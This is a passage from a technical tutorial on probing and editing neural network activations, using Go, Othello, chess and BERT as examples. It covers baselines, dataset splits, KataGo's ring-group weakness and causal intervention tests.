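| Last 500, with a probe fitted to 500 | 150 | 200 |
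| Total | 670 | 1,000 |

Sending the labels without any probe would take 2,000 bits. By the last block the two probes are almost equally good, at 0.3 and 0.4 bits per label, but the probe trained on the activations learned the pattern much sooner. Voita and Titov's second version, the variational code, instead directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights. The two versions gave similar results in their tests.

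A probe on ELMo's word vectors scored 93.7% on real parts of speech and 96.3% on random tags, so accuracy made the meaningless task look easier. Description length, measured with a variational code, was 163 kilobits for the real tags and 267 for the random ones. Accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight of ten probe settings, while description length ranked them correctly in all ten. Researchers still use description length for probing, for example in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025).

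Description length can show that one representation is better than another even when probes on both reach the same accuracy. But a short code doesn't identify what the probe is reading. Most liberty labels would also have short codes if the activations stored the repeated-count sum in a form the probe could easily use. The researcher should therefore compute the description length for the simple inputs too, and check whether the activations give a shorter code than the best of them.

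### Adding the activations to the baseline

Subtracting a baseline's score from a probe's score can hide information that the model has. Suppose a Go model stored only the number of repeats in the repeated-count sum, which is three in position 1 and one in position 2. A probe on its activations would predict liberties badly and might score below the sum alone. But the activations would still contain the information the sum lacks, because subtracting the repeats from the sum gives the exact liberty counts, 5 − 3 = 2 in position 1 and 4 − 1 = 3 in position 2.

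Conditional probing, which Hewitt and colleagues introduced, avoids this mistake. The researcher fits one probe to the baseline *B* and another to *B* together with the activations *H*, and takes the difference:

gain = score(*B*, *H*) − score(*B*)

To keep the two probes the same size, the baseline-only probe receives zeros in place of the activations. In the Go example, the baseline would be the sum, and the probe that also receives activations could reach perfect accuracy by subtraction.

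Hewitt and colleagues applied the method to RoBERTa, another language model. Earlier probe scores had suggested that information about parts of speech faded in its later layers. Using the original word vectors as a baseline, they found that only the information already in those vectors faded, and that what the model had added from context lasted into deeper layers. A Go model's later layers might similarly discard the colours of individual stones but keep facts about whole chains.

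Garg also ran this test on Othello-GPT, using the record of who had placed each disc as the baseline.

| Accuracy of linear probes | Black/white | Mine/theirs |
|---|---|---|
| Disc placement | 0.768 | 0.808 |
| Activations | 0.745 | 0.986 |
| Both | 0.767 | 0.989 |
| Gain from adding activations | −0.001 | 0.180 |

The activations add nothing to the linear black/white probe, so the kind of hidden contribution in the Go example did not cause its low score. With the mine/theirs labels, the activations add almost everything that was missing.

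A positive gain on new positions shows that the probe recovers more than the baseline, and a model that stores only what the baseline lacks can still produce one. But the result applies only to the baseline the researcher supplied. If that baseline is the neighbours' colours, the gain could come from the repeated-count sum.

The size of a gain is also hard to judge without a ceiling. In Garg's simulated studies, the gain for one quantity fell from 0.58 to 0.31 when the data became noisier, but the headroom also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, so the gain divided by the headroom was 0.95 both times. For Othello, the same calculation gives 0.02 for black/white and 0.94 for mine/theirs, close to the ordinary normalized scores of −0.07 and 0.93 from the same linear probes.

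With ideal predictors, the conditional version cannot be lower than the ordinary one, because adding the baseline can only help. A large difference between them would mean that the model has discarded some of the simple information but kept what it computed from that information. If a Go model's liberty probe falls below the repeated-count floor, this comparison should come before any conclusion that the model does not count liberties.

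## Choosing positions that separate the concepts

A baseline exposes a shortcut only if the test set contains positions where the shortcut fails. If every group with many liberties in the test set is alive and every group with few is dead, a probe that detects only liberties will get a perfect score for status. Near-copies of training positions in the test set can also inflate a score.

### Repeated positions and problem families

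A Go position has up to 16 equivalent forms. The board has eight rotations and reflections, and swapping the colours of the stones along with the side to play doubles that number. The liberties, eyes and status are the same in every form.

Adding these forms easily enlarges a dataset, but adding them before a random split puts an equivalent of nearly every test position into the training set. With an 80/20 split, the chance that all 15 equivalents of a test position stay out of the training set is 0.2¹⁵, or about one in 30 billion. To avoid this, a program can write out all 16 forms of each position as lines of symbols, use the alphabetically first one as a label, and keep positions with the same label in the same set. The researcher can add the other forms after the split.

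This doesn't catch looser copies. A shape on the side of the board can slide along the edge, and a problem can gain a stone that doesn't affect the answer. Tsumego collections also repeat well-known shapes, so it is safer to split by problem family than by individual problem. A family is all the positions that share a contested shape, together with their solutions and variations. A solver's relevance zones mark the stones that matter, so they could help to identify families.

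The precision of a score also depends on the number of families. If a probe is right on 90% of 100 unrelated problems, the standard error is 3 percentage points. Testing all 16 forms of each problem and treating them as 1,600 independent results would shrink the calculated error to 0.75 points, even though the test still contains only 100 unrelated problems.

The ladder test in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* shows why the split between training and test positions matters. The researchers froze two networks trained on human games and trained an extra output on each to predict whether a stone could escape from a ladder. Half the examples were escapes, so always giving the same answer would score 50%. The probe scored 59.15% on a purely convolutional network and 80.01% on one that also had transformer blocks. All the ladders came from one collection of games,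 and a ladder can stay on the board for many moves. Unless the researchers kept all positions from a game on the same side of the split, the test set could have contained near-copies of training positions, which would have raised both scores. These near-copies probably don't explain the gap, since both networks would have benefited.

### Separating liberties, eyes and status

Groups with many liberties are usually alive. Suppose a collection of 1,000 groups looks like this:

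| | Alive | Not alive |
|---|---|---|
| Four or more liberties | 450 | 50 |
| One to three liberties | 50 | 450 |

Calling a group alive if it has at least four liberties, and dead otherwise, is right 90% of the time. A baseline that uses only liberties would show how well this shortcut works, but not whether the probe relies on it. The researcher can check this by testing the probe on 50 groups from each combination of status (alive or dead) and liberty count (at least four or fewer), where the shortcut is right only half the time. Using a solver to supply more examples of the rare combinations is better than discarding 800 groups to balance the set.

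The two positions from earlier, with small changes, fill all four cells of such a table:

| | Alive | Not alive |
|---|---|---|
| Three liberties | Position 1 without the white stone on A3 | Position 2 (unsettled) |
| Two liberties | Position 1 | Position 2 after White B1 (dead) |

Removing the white stone on A3 gives Black an outside liberty and leaves both eyes intact. The two groups in each row have the same number of liberties but different statuses. A probe that uses only the liberty count must predict the same status for both, so it gets exactly one of them right. It therefore gets both right in 0% of pairs, whereas flipping a coin for each group would get both right in 25% of pairs on average.

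Counting black stones is still enough to classify these four positions correctly, because each living group has six stones and each of the other two has five. Using pairs from many families and varying the change that decides the status removes this shortcut. For example, if Black fills C1 in position 1, the group grows to seven stones but dies, because its only remaining liberty is A1.

Eyes are harder to separate from status, because a group with two real eyes is alive by definition, so no table can include a dead group with two. Groups with a single eye space are more useful. If a group surrounds four empty points in a line and has no other liberties, it is alive. If the four points form a square, it is dead even when its owner plays first, because that move leaves three points and the opponent then takes the middle one. Both groups have four liberties and one enclosed space, so neither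 count distinguishes them.

The researcher can also train a probe on one combination and test it on another. A status probe fitted only to groups with two liberties cannot learn to use the liberty count, because the count never varies. If it still ranks living groups above dead ones when the groups have three, four or five liberties, it is using other information that predicts status.

A harder test trains the probe only on the two common cells of the first table and tests it on the two rare ones. A success would be impressive, but the probe could also fail when the model represents both liberties and status. The two predict the labels equally well in the training cells, so the probe may learn whichever is easier to read.

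### Why right angles are weak evidence

A linear probe's weights define a direction among the activations. Even if the directions for liberties and status are at right angles, the model may not represent the two concepts separately.

But a model might store the liberty count twice, in its first and second activations. A liberty probe might then read the first, with weights (1, 0), while a status probe fitted to the lopsided collection above might read the second, with weights (0, 1). The two directions would be at right angles even though both probes read the liberty count.

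The angle between weight vectors *w* and *v* depends on *w*ᵀ*v*, while the covariance of the two probes' outputs is *w*ᵀΣ*v*, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. A right angle therefore guarantees uncorrelated outputs only if the activations all have the same variance and are uncorrelated with each other. Chance would also produce nearly a right angle, because two random directions among 512 activations have a typical cosine of about 1/√512 = 0.044, or within about three degrees of a right angle.

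The angle is even less informative if the researcher built the probes to be orthogonal. Replacing *v* with *v* − (*w*ᵀ*v* / *w*ᵀ*w*)*w* makes the probe orthogonal to *w* whatever the model represents. After this change, the probe may lose hardly any accuracy if the activations contain the same information in several places. Yang, Meng and Wen's claim of orthogonality for their Go model therefore needs support from other tests.

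Matched pairs of positions provide a better test. Removing the white stone on A3 from position 1 should change the liberty probe's output and leave the status probe's output about the same. Changing B1 from black to white should do the reverse. If both outputs shift in both cases, the probes haven't separated the concepts, whatever the angle between the probes' directions.

### Long chains

A high average can hide a failure on long chains. If a liberty probe is right on 98% of 900 short chains and 30% of 100 long ones, its overall accuracy is still 91.2%. The researcher should therefore report accuracy by the number of stones and by the greatest distance between two stones, counted in steps along the chain. A solid 4×4 block and a straight line can both have 16 stones, but the greatest distance is six steps in the block and 15 in the line.

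Distance matters because a model's depth can limit its reach. Ye and colleagues proved a limit of 3^*L* steps for a simplified transformer with *L* layers, which is exact when the weights are non-negative. As the theory predicts, trained models with two and three layers were at least 99% accurate on pairs of points up to 9 and 27 steps apart, respectively, and unreliable beyond that. An ordinary two-layer transformer had the same 9-step limit. A sharp drop in a liberty probe's accuracy at a particular distance could therefore mean that the Go model is too shallow.

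Models can also fail on chains within their limit. Ye and colleagues trained one-layer models, which can reach three steps, on graphs where connected points were at most two steps apart. The models did not extend the method to longer chains. A Go model trained mostly on short chains might have the same weakness, however many layers it has.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, note that, under standard conjectures, no transformer of fixed depth can solve connectivity for graphs of every size. They prove that depth growing with the logarithm of the graph's size is enough. Their construction uses 32 layers for 128 points and 80 for 2.1 billion, which is two more layers per doubling. At that rate, the 361 points of a full-size board would take about 36 layers. Ye and colleagues' formula gives six layers for their simplified model. Neither figure is a proven minimum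 for an ordinary model.

*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) shows that, assuming a conjecture about parallel computing, depth must grow at least with the logarithm of the distance unless the model is very wide. This sets no definite minimum for Go, because a model with 512 numbers per vector is already wider than the number of points on the board. But the proof relies on the difficulty of distinguishing one long loop from two loops half as long, which suggests a good test. Each point has two neighbours in both cases, so a model can only tell them apart by tracing the connections.

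The number of chains may matter as well as their length. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, models did worse as the number of separate chains rose, and enlarging the graph helped more than enlarging the model. However, the finding may not apply to Go models, because each model in the paper learned one fixed graph from examples, while a Go model receives a different arrangement of stones each time.

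If a liberty probe fails on long chains, the model may have mistraced the chain or miscounted its liberties. A probe that predicts whether two stones belong to the same chain can test the tracing separately. *I Walk the Line* (2026) uses a suitable design to study how vision transformers, which process images as a set of patches, bind parts of an object together. For two patches with activations *x* and *y*, its probe computes σ(*xWy*ᵀ + *b*), where σ turns the score into a probability. *W* is symmetric, so the order of the patches makes no difference.

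In Go, *x* and *y* would be the activations at two stones of the same colour. Connected and unconnected pairs should be matched for distance on the board, because nearby stones are more likely to be connected. With 512 activations, *W* has 131,328 free weights, so this probe needs the same baselines as any other flexible one.

### Ring-shaped groups

The best-known failure of strong Go programs involves large groups that link back to themselves in a ring. The attacker builds a small group and lets the program surround it, then surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties. The program treats the ring as safe until capture is unavoidable. In one game on the project page *Vision transformer*, the program completed its ring on move 248, could no longer save the ring after move 283 and lost it on move 335.

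Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2025). The original attacker had beaten a 2022 version of KataGo in 97% of games at 4,096 visits. The table shows the results of attackers retrained against each defended program, with the defended program searching 65,536 positions per move.

| Defence | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|
| KataGo's own training on ring positions, up to May 2024 | 56% |
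| Nine rounds of training against successive attackers | 42% |
| A vision transformer in place of a convolutional network | 78% |

In the nine-round defence, the program quickly learned to beat each attacker more than 95% of the time at 256 visits, but new attackers kept finding rings that it misjudged. The rings differed in size, location and the shape of the group inside. People find these variants about equally easy to defend against, but what the program learned from one did not carry over smoothly to the next. Testing only on familiar rings would have made the defence look excellent, so a probing study should hold out whole types of ring, not just individual positions.

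The programs known to have the weakness used, or probably used, convolutional networks, in which each layer combines information only from nearby points. Tseng and colleagues tried a vision transformer because attention can connect any two points directly. Their 16-layer model, trained on its own games, reached the level of top professionals at 32,768 visits but still misjudged rings, even on 11×11 boards. Convolution therefore can't be the whole explanation, although Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem.

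Transformer blocks did help in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. Two networks predicted who would own each point in 24 ring games, on a scale from −1 to 1. The mean squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the one that mixed convolutional and transformer blocks, and the original attacker's success rate fell from 70.44% to 23.91%. But always predicting 0 would give an error of about 1, so the mixed network's predictions were still far from reliable. It could have been right about most rings and completely wrong about roughly a quarter of them, which would fit both its error and the attacker's success rate. It was also tested only against the original attacker, whereas Tseng and colleagues retrained their attacker against each defence.

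KataGo (2026) released its first transformer networks in July and switched its main training run to them in late August. Its announcements describe these networks as stronger and more efficient than all earlier models but give no results for rings.

### Are liberties counted more than once?

Wu has proposed an explanation for the failure. In a convolutional network, information travels from neighbour to neighbour, one layer at a time. The network could count liberties by having each stone pass along a running count in each direction, adding its own liberties. This works for a chain with ends, but in a large ring the messages never reach an end, so the network keeps adding the same liberties. Wu, writing as lightvector in *Ars Technica article about go*, suggests that the network may count eyes the same way.

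A simple version of the method shows how large the error could be. Number the stones in order around the ring, and let *ℓ*ᵢ be the number of liberties next to stone *i*, with no liberty shared between stones. After *k* rounds of messages, stone *i* has the total

*ℓ*ᵢ + Σⱼ (*ℓ*ᵢ₋ⱼ + *ℓ*ᵢ₊ⱼ), for *j* = 1 to *k*

In a straight chain, the sum stops at the two ends, so each liberty counts once. In a ring of *n* stones, the numbering wraps around, so after *n* rounds each direction has covered the whole ring and the total is at least twice the true count. For example, a ring of 20 stones with six liberties would appear to have at least 12.

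Wu's best evidence comes from edited positions. The misjudgement consistently disappears when the ring is cut, even if the group inside remains surrounded. Whether the ring's liberties are mostly outside it or shared with the inner group doesn't seem to matter. Small loops around a single eye cause no trouble, which Wu thinks is because they are common and small enough for a few layers to recognize. Large rings that aren't already safe for other reasons probably occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, so training does little to reward a more complicated method. When KataGo began starting a few tenths of a percent of its training games from ring positions, many of its predictions changed greatly within two months.

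This is still a hypothesis. Wu had more than 70% confidence in the general idea that convolution and scarce data explain the failure, but that was before Tseng and colleagues found the same weakness in a transformer. Their result weakens the part about convolution but not the part about scarce data. A transformer could also count liberties repeatedly in another way. The method Ye and colleagues describe finds connections by counting the walks between two points, and two points on a ring can be joined by walks in both directions. The walk count is enough to tell whether the points are connected, but a model that weighted each liberty by the number of walks to it would count some liberties too often.

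The edited positions show that rings change a network's evaluation, but not that the network counts anything twice. To test for double counting more directly, a researcher could fit a regression probe to predict liberty counts on chains without large loops, then apply it unchanged to matched pairs of closed and cut rings with the same true number of liberties. Removing a stone to cut a ring usually creates a new liberty, so the researcher would have to adjust the surrounding stones to keep the counts equal.

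| Probe's liberty count | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| Right for cut rings, far too high for closed ones | The model counts liberties repeatedly |
| Right for both, but the model still judges the closed ring safe | The mistake arises elsewhere, perhaps in counting eyes |
| Too high for some closed rings and too low for others | The model or the probe handles unfamiliar shapes badly |

The rings should have few liberties, perhaps four to six, so that a doubled count stays within the range in the probe's training data. A probe that puts all counts of eight or more in one class could hide the doubling. The researcher should also check that a probe for something local, such as the number of empty points next to each stone, works equally well on closed and cut rings. If this probe also fails on closed rings, the liberty probe's errors may not be counting errors.

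Comparing rings that have one eye with rings that have none gives a sharper test of whether the model fails because it recounts eyes or because it recounts liberties. Recounting could make one eye count as two, but it cannot create an eye where there is none. If the model recounts eyes, it should therefore misjudge only the rings with one eye. If it recounts liberties, it should misjudge both kinds. A solver should provide the labels, because the usual diagonal test can reject eyes that are real because of the ring.

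## Testing whether the model uses what the probe finds

A liberty probe that beats every baseline on well-chosen positions shows that the activations contain liberty counts in an accessible form. But the model may not use those counts to choose its moves, and testing whether it does requires an intervention.

### How readable information can go unused

A transformer computes the score of each move *m* as a weighted sum *u*ₘ·*x* of its final vector *x*, after a rescaling step. Shifting *x* by an amount *α* along a direction *w* changes that score by *α*(*u*ₘ·*w*), which is zero if *u*ₘ and *w* are perpendicular. A 5×5 board has 25 possible moves, so a final vector of 512 numbers has at least 487 dimensions that affect no move's score, all of which a probe can read.

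Some of this information may be left over from earlier steps. A Go model might use liberty counts in its third layer to find captures, and the counts could stay in the vector afterwards because each layer adds to what is already there. Other information may never have had a use. *From States to Dynamics* reports that linear probes on Othello-GPT can tell whether a move was illegal. The model was trained only on legal games, so detecting illegal moves could not have improved its predictions. The probes may only be detecting how unfamiliar the sequence is. The paper leaves the causal question to future work.

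Hazineh and colleagues found a clear case of information that a probe could read but the model did not use. In their eight-layer Othello model, linear probes were close to their best accuracy in the last two layers, yet editing the board representation there had no effect on the next move, while editing it in the middle layers did. They also trained a one-layer model, which predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. A probe could read the board from this model about as well as from the first layer of the larger one, but edits again failed to change the moves as expected.

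The rules of Othello suggest why. A move is legal only if an opposing disc lies next to the tile and one of the player's own discs lies further along the same line. After the last layer, the model computes only a weighted sum, which cannot check for that combination. If the board is readable only at that point, the model cannot use it to determine which moves are legal.

### How to edit the activations

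Suppose a linear probe has weights *w*_old for the concept's current value and *w*_new for the value we want. An edit takes four steps:

1. Run the model normally and record its move probabilities and the outputs of all the probes.
2. Run it again up to a chosen layer and replace the activations *x* with *x* + *αv*, where *v* is the difference *w*_new − *w*_old scaled to length 1.
3. Let the model finish, repeating the shift at later layers if necessary.
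4. Compare the new move probabilities with the old ones and with what the edited concept implies.

The shift raises the probe's score for the new value, relative to the old one, by *α* times the length of *w*_new − *w*_old. The researcher can therefore calculate the smallest *α* that changes the probe's answer. Changing the moves may require a larger shift, which can also push the activations far outside their normal range. In a chess model that Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar edited, shifts much smaller than half the length of the normalized activations did little, and shifts ten times larger produced nonsense.

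Another option is to copy the size of the shift from a real position. If *x*_base comes from an unsettled group and *x*_source from a living one, the edit is

*x*′ = *x*_base + (*v*·*x*_source − *v*·*x*_base)*v*

This replaces the unsettled position's value along *v* with the living group's and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. The new value occurs naturally, but the resulting vector may not.

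An activation edit can try to change the stones, liberties, eyes or status alone. On a serialized board, it would be easier to change the input by putting a black stone on B1, but that changes all four at once, so it can't show which of them the model uses.

### Edits to Othello-GPT

Li and colleagues used their nonlinear probes to edit Othello-GPT's activations. A nonlinear probe gives no single direction to move the activations in, so they adjusted them in small steps, each of which lowered the probe's loss for the board they wanted. Each edit flipped one disc by changing the activations at the latest move in five successive layers, ending with the last. They then took the model's top *N* predictions, where *N* is the number of legal moves on the edited board, and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out.

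Nanda and colleagues repeated the test with linear probes, adding the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at each layer. The table gives the average number of errors per case, always counted against the edited board.

| Edit | Probe | Errors without the edit | Errors with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc, giving a board that legal play can reach | Nonlinear | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Flip a disc, giving a board that legal play cannot reach | Nonlinear | 2.59 | 0.06 |
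| Flip a disc | Linear | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | Linear | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Flip a disc after move 30 | Linear | 1.99 | 0.11 |
| Remove the sign that a disc has just flipped | Linear | 1.69 | 0.49 |

This is strong evidence that the model uses the board state that the probe finds. The unreachable boards matter most, because the model cannot have memorized the right moves for a position that never occurs. Flipping a disc is also a good test because the tile stays occupied, so every move that becomes legal or illegal is on a different tile. The edit therefore cannot succeed just by raising or lowering the score of the flipped tile.

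More surprisingly, from about move 30 the correct legal moves often became readable at an earlier layer than the complete board, which suggests that the model has a shortcut that doesn't need the whole board. Yet the edits still worked late in the game. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model may contain several mechanisms for finding legal moves. A successful edit therefore shows that the board affects the prediction, but not that the model depends on it alone.

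### Edits to a chess model

In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) edited a 12-layer model trained on moves from online chess games. For each position, they took the piece the model was most likely to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece on that square, as if removing the piece from the board. They measured the share of the model's probability that went to legal moves.

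The unedited model put 99.7% of its probability on moves that were legal on the real board, but only 41.0% on moves that would remain legal without the piece. After the edit, the second share rose to 88.8%, averaged over about 498,000 edits. The model's top choice stayed the same in only 0.05% of cases.

Despite the paper's title, these numbers mostly support the view that the model uses the board. But a high score alone doesn't show that the edit removed the piece from the model's board. If the edit only stopped the model from choosing that piece, the legal share would still be about 99% after rescaling the remaining probability to add up to 1, because nearly all of it was already on legal moves.

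Another edit in the same paper provides the best reply. After two opening moves, the model gave a 75.8% probability to White's e4 pawn capturing a black pawn. Davis and colleagues then edited four other squares to rearrange Black's pawns so that the e4 pawn could not move. After the edit, the model gave almost no probability to moving the e4 pawn and 76% to moving the d2 pawn. Suppressing one square's score does not explain this as easily, because the edit did not touch e4. But this is a single example, and a large set of such edits would be much more convincing.

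### An edit for position 2

Legality is a poor measure of success for a Go model, because changing a group's status affects which moves are good but hardly affects which are legal. *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) uses a more suitable measure for models that solve a 2×2 Rubik's cube. It replaces the model's representation of the current cube with that of another cube, then checks whether the predicted move is good for the replacement. This intervention succeeded more often in models trained explicitly to represent the cube's state, which suggests that they relied on that representation more.

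In position 2, Black's group is unsettled and B1 is the key point for both sides. The table lists some edits and the effect each should have if the model uses the concept.

| Edit | Side to play | Expected change |
|---|---|---|
| Black's group from unsettled to alive | Black or White | B1 becomes less likely |
| Black's chain from three liberties to one | White | A1, B1 and C1 together become more likely |
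| White's pair on E2 and E1 from one liberty to three | Black | E3 becomes less likely |

The status edit requires a model that can pass or play elsewhere. If it can choose only among A1, B1 and C1, any probability taken from B1 must go to A1 or C1, which are no better when the group is already alive. The model must also have been trained on settled groups, not just on the first moves of tsumego. Otherwise the edit could fail because the model never learned what to play when a group is settled.

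A fall in B1's probability is weak evidence by itself, since almost any damage to the activations can make a model's top choice less likely. The reverse edit is a stronger test. If we edit the activations to change a group around four empty points in a straight line from alive to unsettled, the two middle points should become more likely moves. Random damage is unlikely to raise the probability of those two points in particular across many positions.

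The liberty edit is also ambiguous, because a count of one does not specify which liberty is left. The model might raise the probability of a move at any of the three points. B1 is already White's best move, so a rise at A1 or C1 would be more informative. A cleaner test would use an opposing chain with two liberties, neither of which is a good move in the real position. Reducing its count to one should make the model more likely to play at least one of them.

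The last edit in the table suits a model trained on whole games, where Black would naturally play E3 to capture the pair. A model trained on life-and-death problems may have learned to treat White's wall as safe and ignore E3 from the start.

### Controls for an edit

Suppose the status edit lowers B1's probability from 0.80 to 0.30. Before concluding that the model uses status, we should rule out simpler explanations.

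| Control | Expected result if the model uses status | What another result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| A random direction of equal length | B1 stays near 0.80 | Any disturbance lowers B1 |
| The direction for an unrelated concept | B1 stays near 0.80 | The effect is not specific to status |
| Moves around a distant group | Their probabilities keep the same proportions to one another | The edit has disrupted the whole prediction |
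| Probes for stones, liberties and eyes, read before and after | Their outputs stay the same | The edit has changed something else that could explain the effect |

The chess edits passed the random-direction test, because a random vector of the same length left the top choice unchanged in 98.75% of cases. But this is not a demanding control, since vectors that resemble real activations can have large effects even when they do not encode the intended change. Davis and colleagues also added a vector taken from the model's own activations six symbols later in the same game, scaled to the same length, and this reduced the probability on legal moves from 99.7% to 55.0%. A fairer control for Go would use the difference between the activations of two positions where the group has the same status.

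A direction that looks different from the status direction may still not be a neutral control. *MetaOthello* studied models trained on two versions of Othello with different rules. A probe fitted to one version could edit the board in the other almost as well as that version's own probe, even when the two probes' weights were only moderately similar. For the unrelated concept, the number of black stones in a distant corner would therefore be a safer choice than the number of eyes.

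Reading the other probes is the most important check in position 2. In the training positions, groups of this shape are usually alive when Black has a stone on B1, as in position 1, so the probe's "alive" direction may include some of the direction for "black stone on B1". Shifting along it could make the model treat B1 as occupied, which would make the move less likely regardless of the group's status. If the stone probe for B1 changes from "empty" to "black", the edit has failed as a test of status.

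One remedy is to remove the stone directions from the edit before applying it. Another is to penalize changes in the other probes' outputs. Li and colleagues tried such a penalty for the other 63 tiles in Othello and found no clear benefit, but their single-disc edits already worked well. A group's status is much more closely tied to the stones around it, so the penalty might help more in Go.

### When later layers undo the edit

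An edit can also fail because the model recomputes the original value. When Li and colleagues flipped a disc in the fifth layer, the probe at the next layer gave the original colour again. The colour stopped reverting only after they repeated the edit in later layers. Nanda and colleagues also had to edit enough layers before the predictions changed. They suggest that later layers still use information from before the edit, or that the model repairs the damage in some other way.

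The problem could be worse for serialized boards. If a researcher edits B1 only in the last symbol's vector, every later layer can still use attention to retrieve the fact that B1 is empty from B1's own vector. The researcher would have to edit both vectors, and perhaps repeat the edits at every later layer.

After an edit, the model should have more difficulty restoring liberties and status than stones, because it has to compute them again. If finding the liberties of a long chain takes three layers, an edit with only two layers left may last. But an edit that late may miss the layers that use liberties to choose moves. Li and colleagues found the same limit in Othello, where editing only the deepest layers changed the board that the probe decoded but left too little computation to change the model's moves accordingly.

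Researchers can't know in advance which layer to edit, so they should vary both the starting layer and the number of layers edited. Reading the concept's probe after each layer shows whether the edit has lasted. If the status reading returns to "unsettled" one layer later, an unchanged prediction for B1 is very weak evidence about whether the model uses status.

Editing every layer maximizes the effect, but *MetaOthello* warns that it may be excessive. It can also add a direction directly to the final vector, where it may change the move scores without further computation. The controls therefore need the same number of edits, in the same layers and at the same symbols. Editing only the last layer is a useful extra test. If that alone lowers B1, the direction may act on the move score itself.

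### When the probe gives the wrong direction

The direction that predicts a concept best is not always the one that changes the model's behaviour. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) explain why with probes that predict a number. Split the activations into uncorrelated directions, the principal components. The fitted weight on each one is

weight = *c* / (*σ*² + *λ*/*n*)

where *c* is the direction's covariance with the concept, *σ*² its variance, *n* the number of examples, and *λ* a penalty on large weights. An ordinary least-squares probe has no penalty, so *λ* = 0. A direction that hardly varies then gets a large weight even if its link to the concept is tiny.

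An invented example shows how large the effect can be:

| | Direction the model uses | Direction it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance with liberties | 2 | 0.001 |
| Variance | 4 | 0.0001 |
| Weight without a penalty | 0.5 | 10 |
| Weight with *λ*/*n* = 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.01 |

The penalty puts nearly all of the probe's weight on the direction the model uses. Without it, the probe's direction lies almost entirely along one the model doesn't use, so an edit along it would do nothing.

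Emneby and colleagues found this when they edited the birth year that Llama-2-7B, a language model, associates with a person. They measured the squared error, in decades, between the model's answer and the birth year they had transferred. The unpenalized probe predicted birth years best, but editing along its direction left the error at 13.7, the same as with no edit. Editing along a penalized probe's direction reduced the error to 7.1. A direction trained specifically to change the output did only slightly better, at 6.4.

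When a probe is trained without a penalty, a failed edit along its liberty direction is weak evidence that the Go model doesn't use liberties. Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty that makes the edits work best. In Go, the researcher should choose it on one set of problems and report how well the edits work on another.

Training a direction to change the moves, as in the last comparison, is riskier because on position 2 the search could find a direction that just lowers B1's score. Before we could call it a status direction, that direction would have to produce the right changes on new shapes where the key point is elsewhere.

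Finding features without labels does not avoid the problem. Davis and colleagues also built edits from sparse autoencoders trained on their chess model, and these barely raised the share of legal moves above the unedited 41%. Linear edits succeeded on the same model, so the failure came from the autoencoder edits, not from the lack of a usable board representation.

### Removing a concept

Instead of changing a concept's value, a researcher can remove the information and see whether the model gets worse. For a single probe direction *w*, the edited activations are

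*x*′ = *x* − ((*w*·*x*) / (*w*·*w*))*w*

so that *w*·*x*′ = 0 for every position. Other directions may still carry the same information. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) therefore fit a new probe after each removal, remove its directions too, and continue until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common class.

"Amnesic Probing" edited the internal representations of BERT, a language model, just before it predicts each word. The edit removed the directions that a probe had used to detect a property. The unedited model predicted about 94% of words correctly, because the words were visible to it in this version of the test. A control edit removed the same number of random directions.

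| Information removed | Directions removed | Accuracy after removal | Accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad parts of speech | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Types of name | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Starts of phrases | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Information about parts of speech clearly matters to BERT's predictions, since removing it did far more damage than removing random directions. The result for grammatical relations is much less informative, because removing them meant removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors, and removing almost any 738 would ruin the predictions. A probe identified the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer, but removing this information did not harm the predictions.

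Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When they hid the words to be predicted, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing information at random lowered it to 57.3%. BERT may therefore make slight use of phrase endings in that setting.

For Go, we could remove status from the activations and measure how often the model still finds the correct first move. The probes should be trained on positions where liberties and status vary independently, because otherwise removing status would also remove much of the liberty count. Elazar and colleagues check for such side effects by giving the model the true labels back and retraining the part of the model after the removal. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the removed concept is enough to explain the damage. With grammatical relations,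 accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, so the removal had also taken other useful information.

If removing group status doesn't change the model's moves, the model may still use status. The method removes only what a linear probe can read, and a later layer could use a nonlinear copy or compute the status again from the board. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes removal as a test of whether information matters to the behaviour, and transferring activations from another input as a test of whether the information is enough to produce it. If removing status makes the model miss B1, and adding "unsettled" to a living group makes the model play the middle points, the two results support each other.

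### Evidence against use

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the boards their probes extracted had no causal role in the predictions of most of their 24 chess models. They tested this without editing any activations. In one test, they built an opponent that chose legal moves to make the board probe as inaccurate as possible. If the model chose its moves from the board the probe reads, this should have provoked many illegal replies. Against one model trained on 10 million random games, this opponent succeeded 54% of the time, compared with 67% for an opponent that played random legal moves. It also did worse than the random opponent against all 12 models trained on random games.

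They also checked whether the illegal moves that the opponent provoked would have been legal on the board the probe read. For models given ordinary next-move training on the three largest training sets, only 14% to 19% of those moves would have been. The rest were illegal even on the probe's board, so errors in that board cannot explain them.

The last test compared two gradients: the direction in which a small change to the activations would most improve the move prediction, and the direction that would most improve the board reading. The two were almost at right angles in every model. Training the models to predict both moves and the board did not change this, and it barely reduced how often they made illegal moves.

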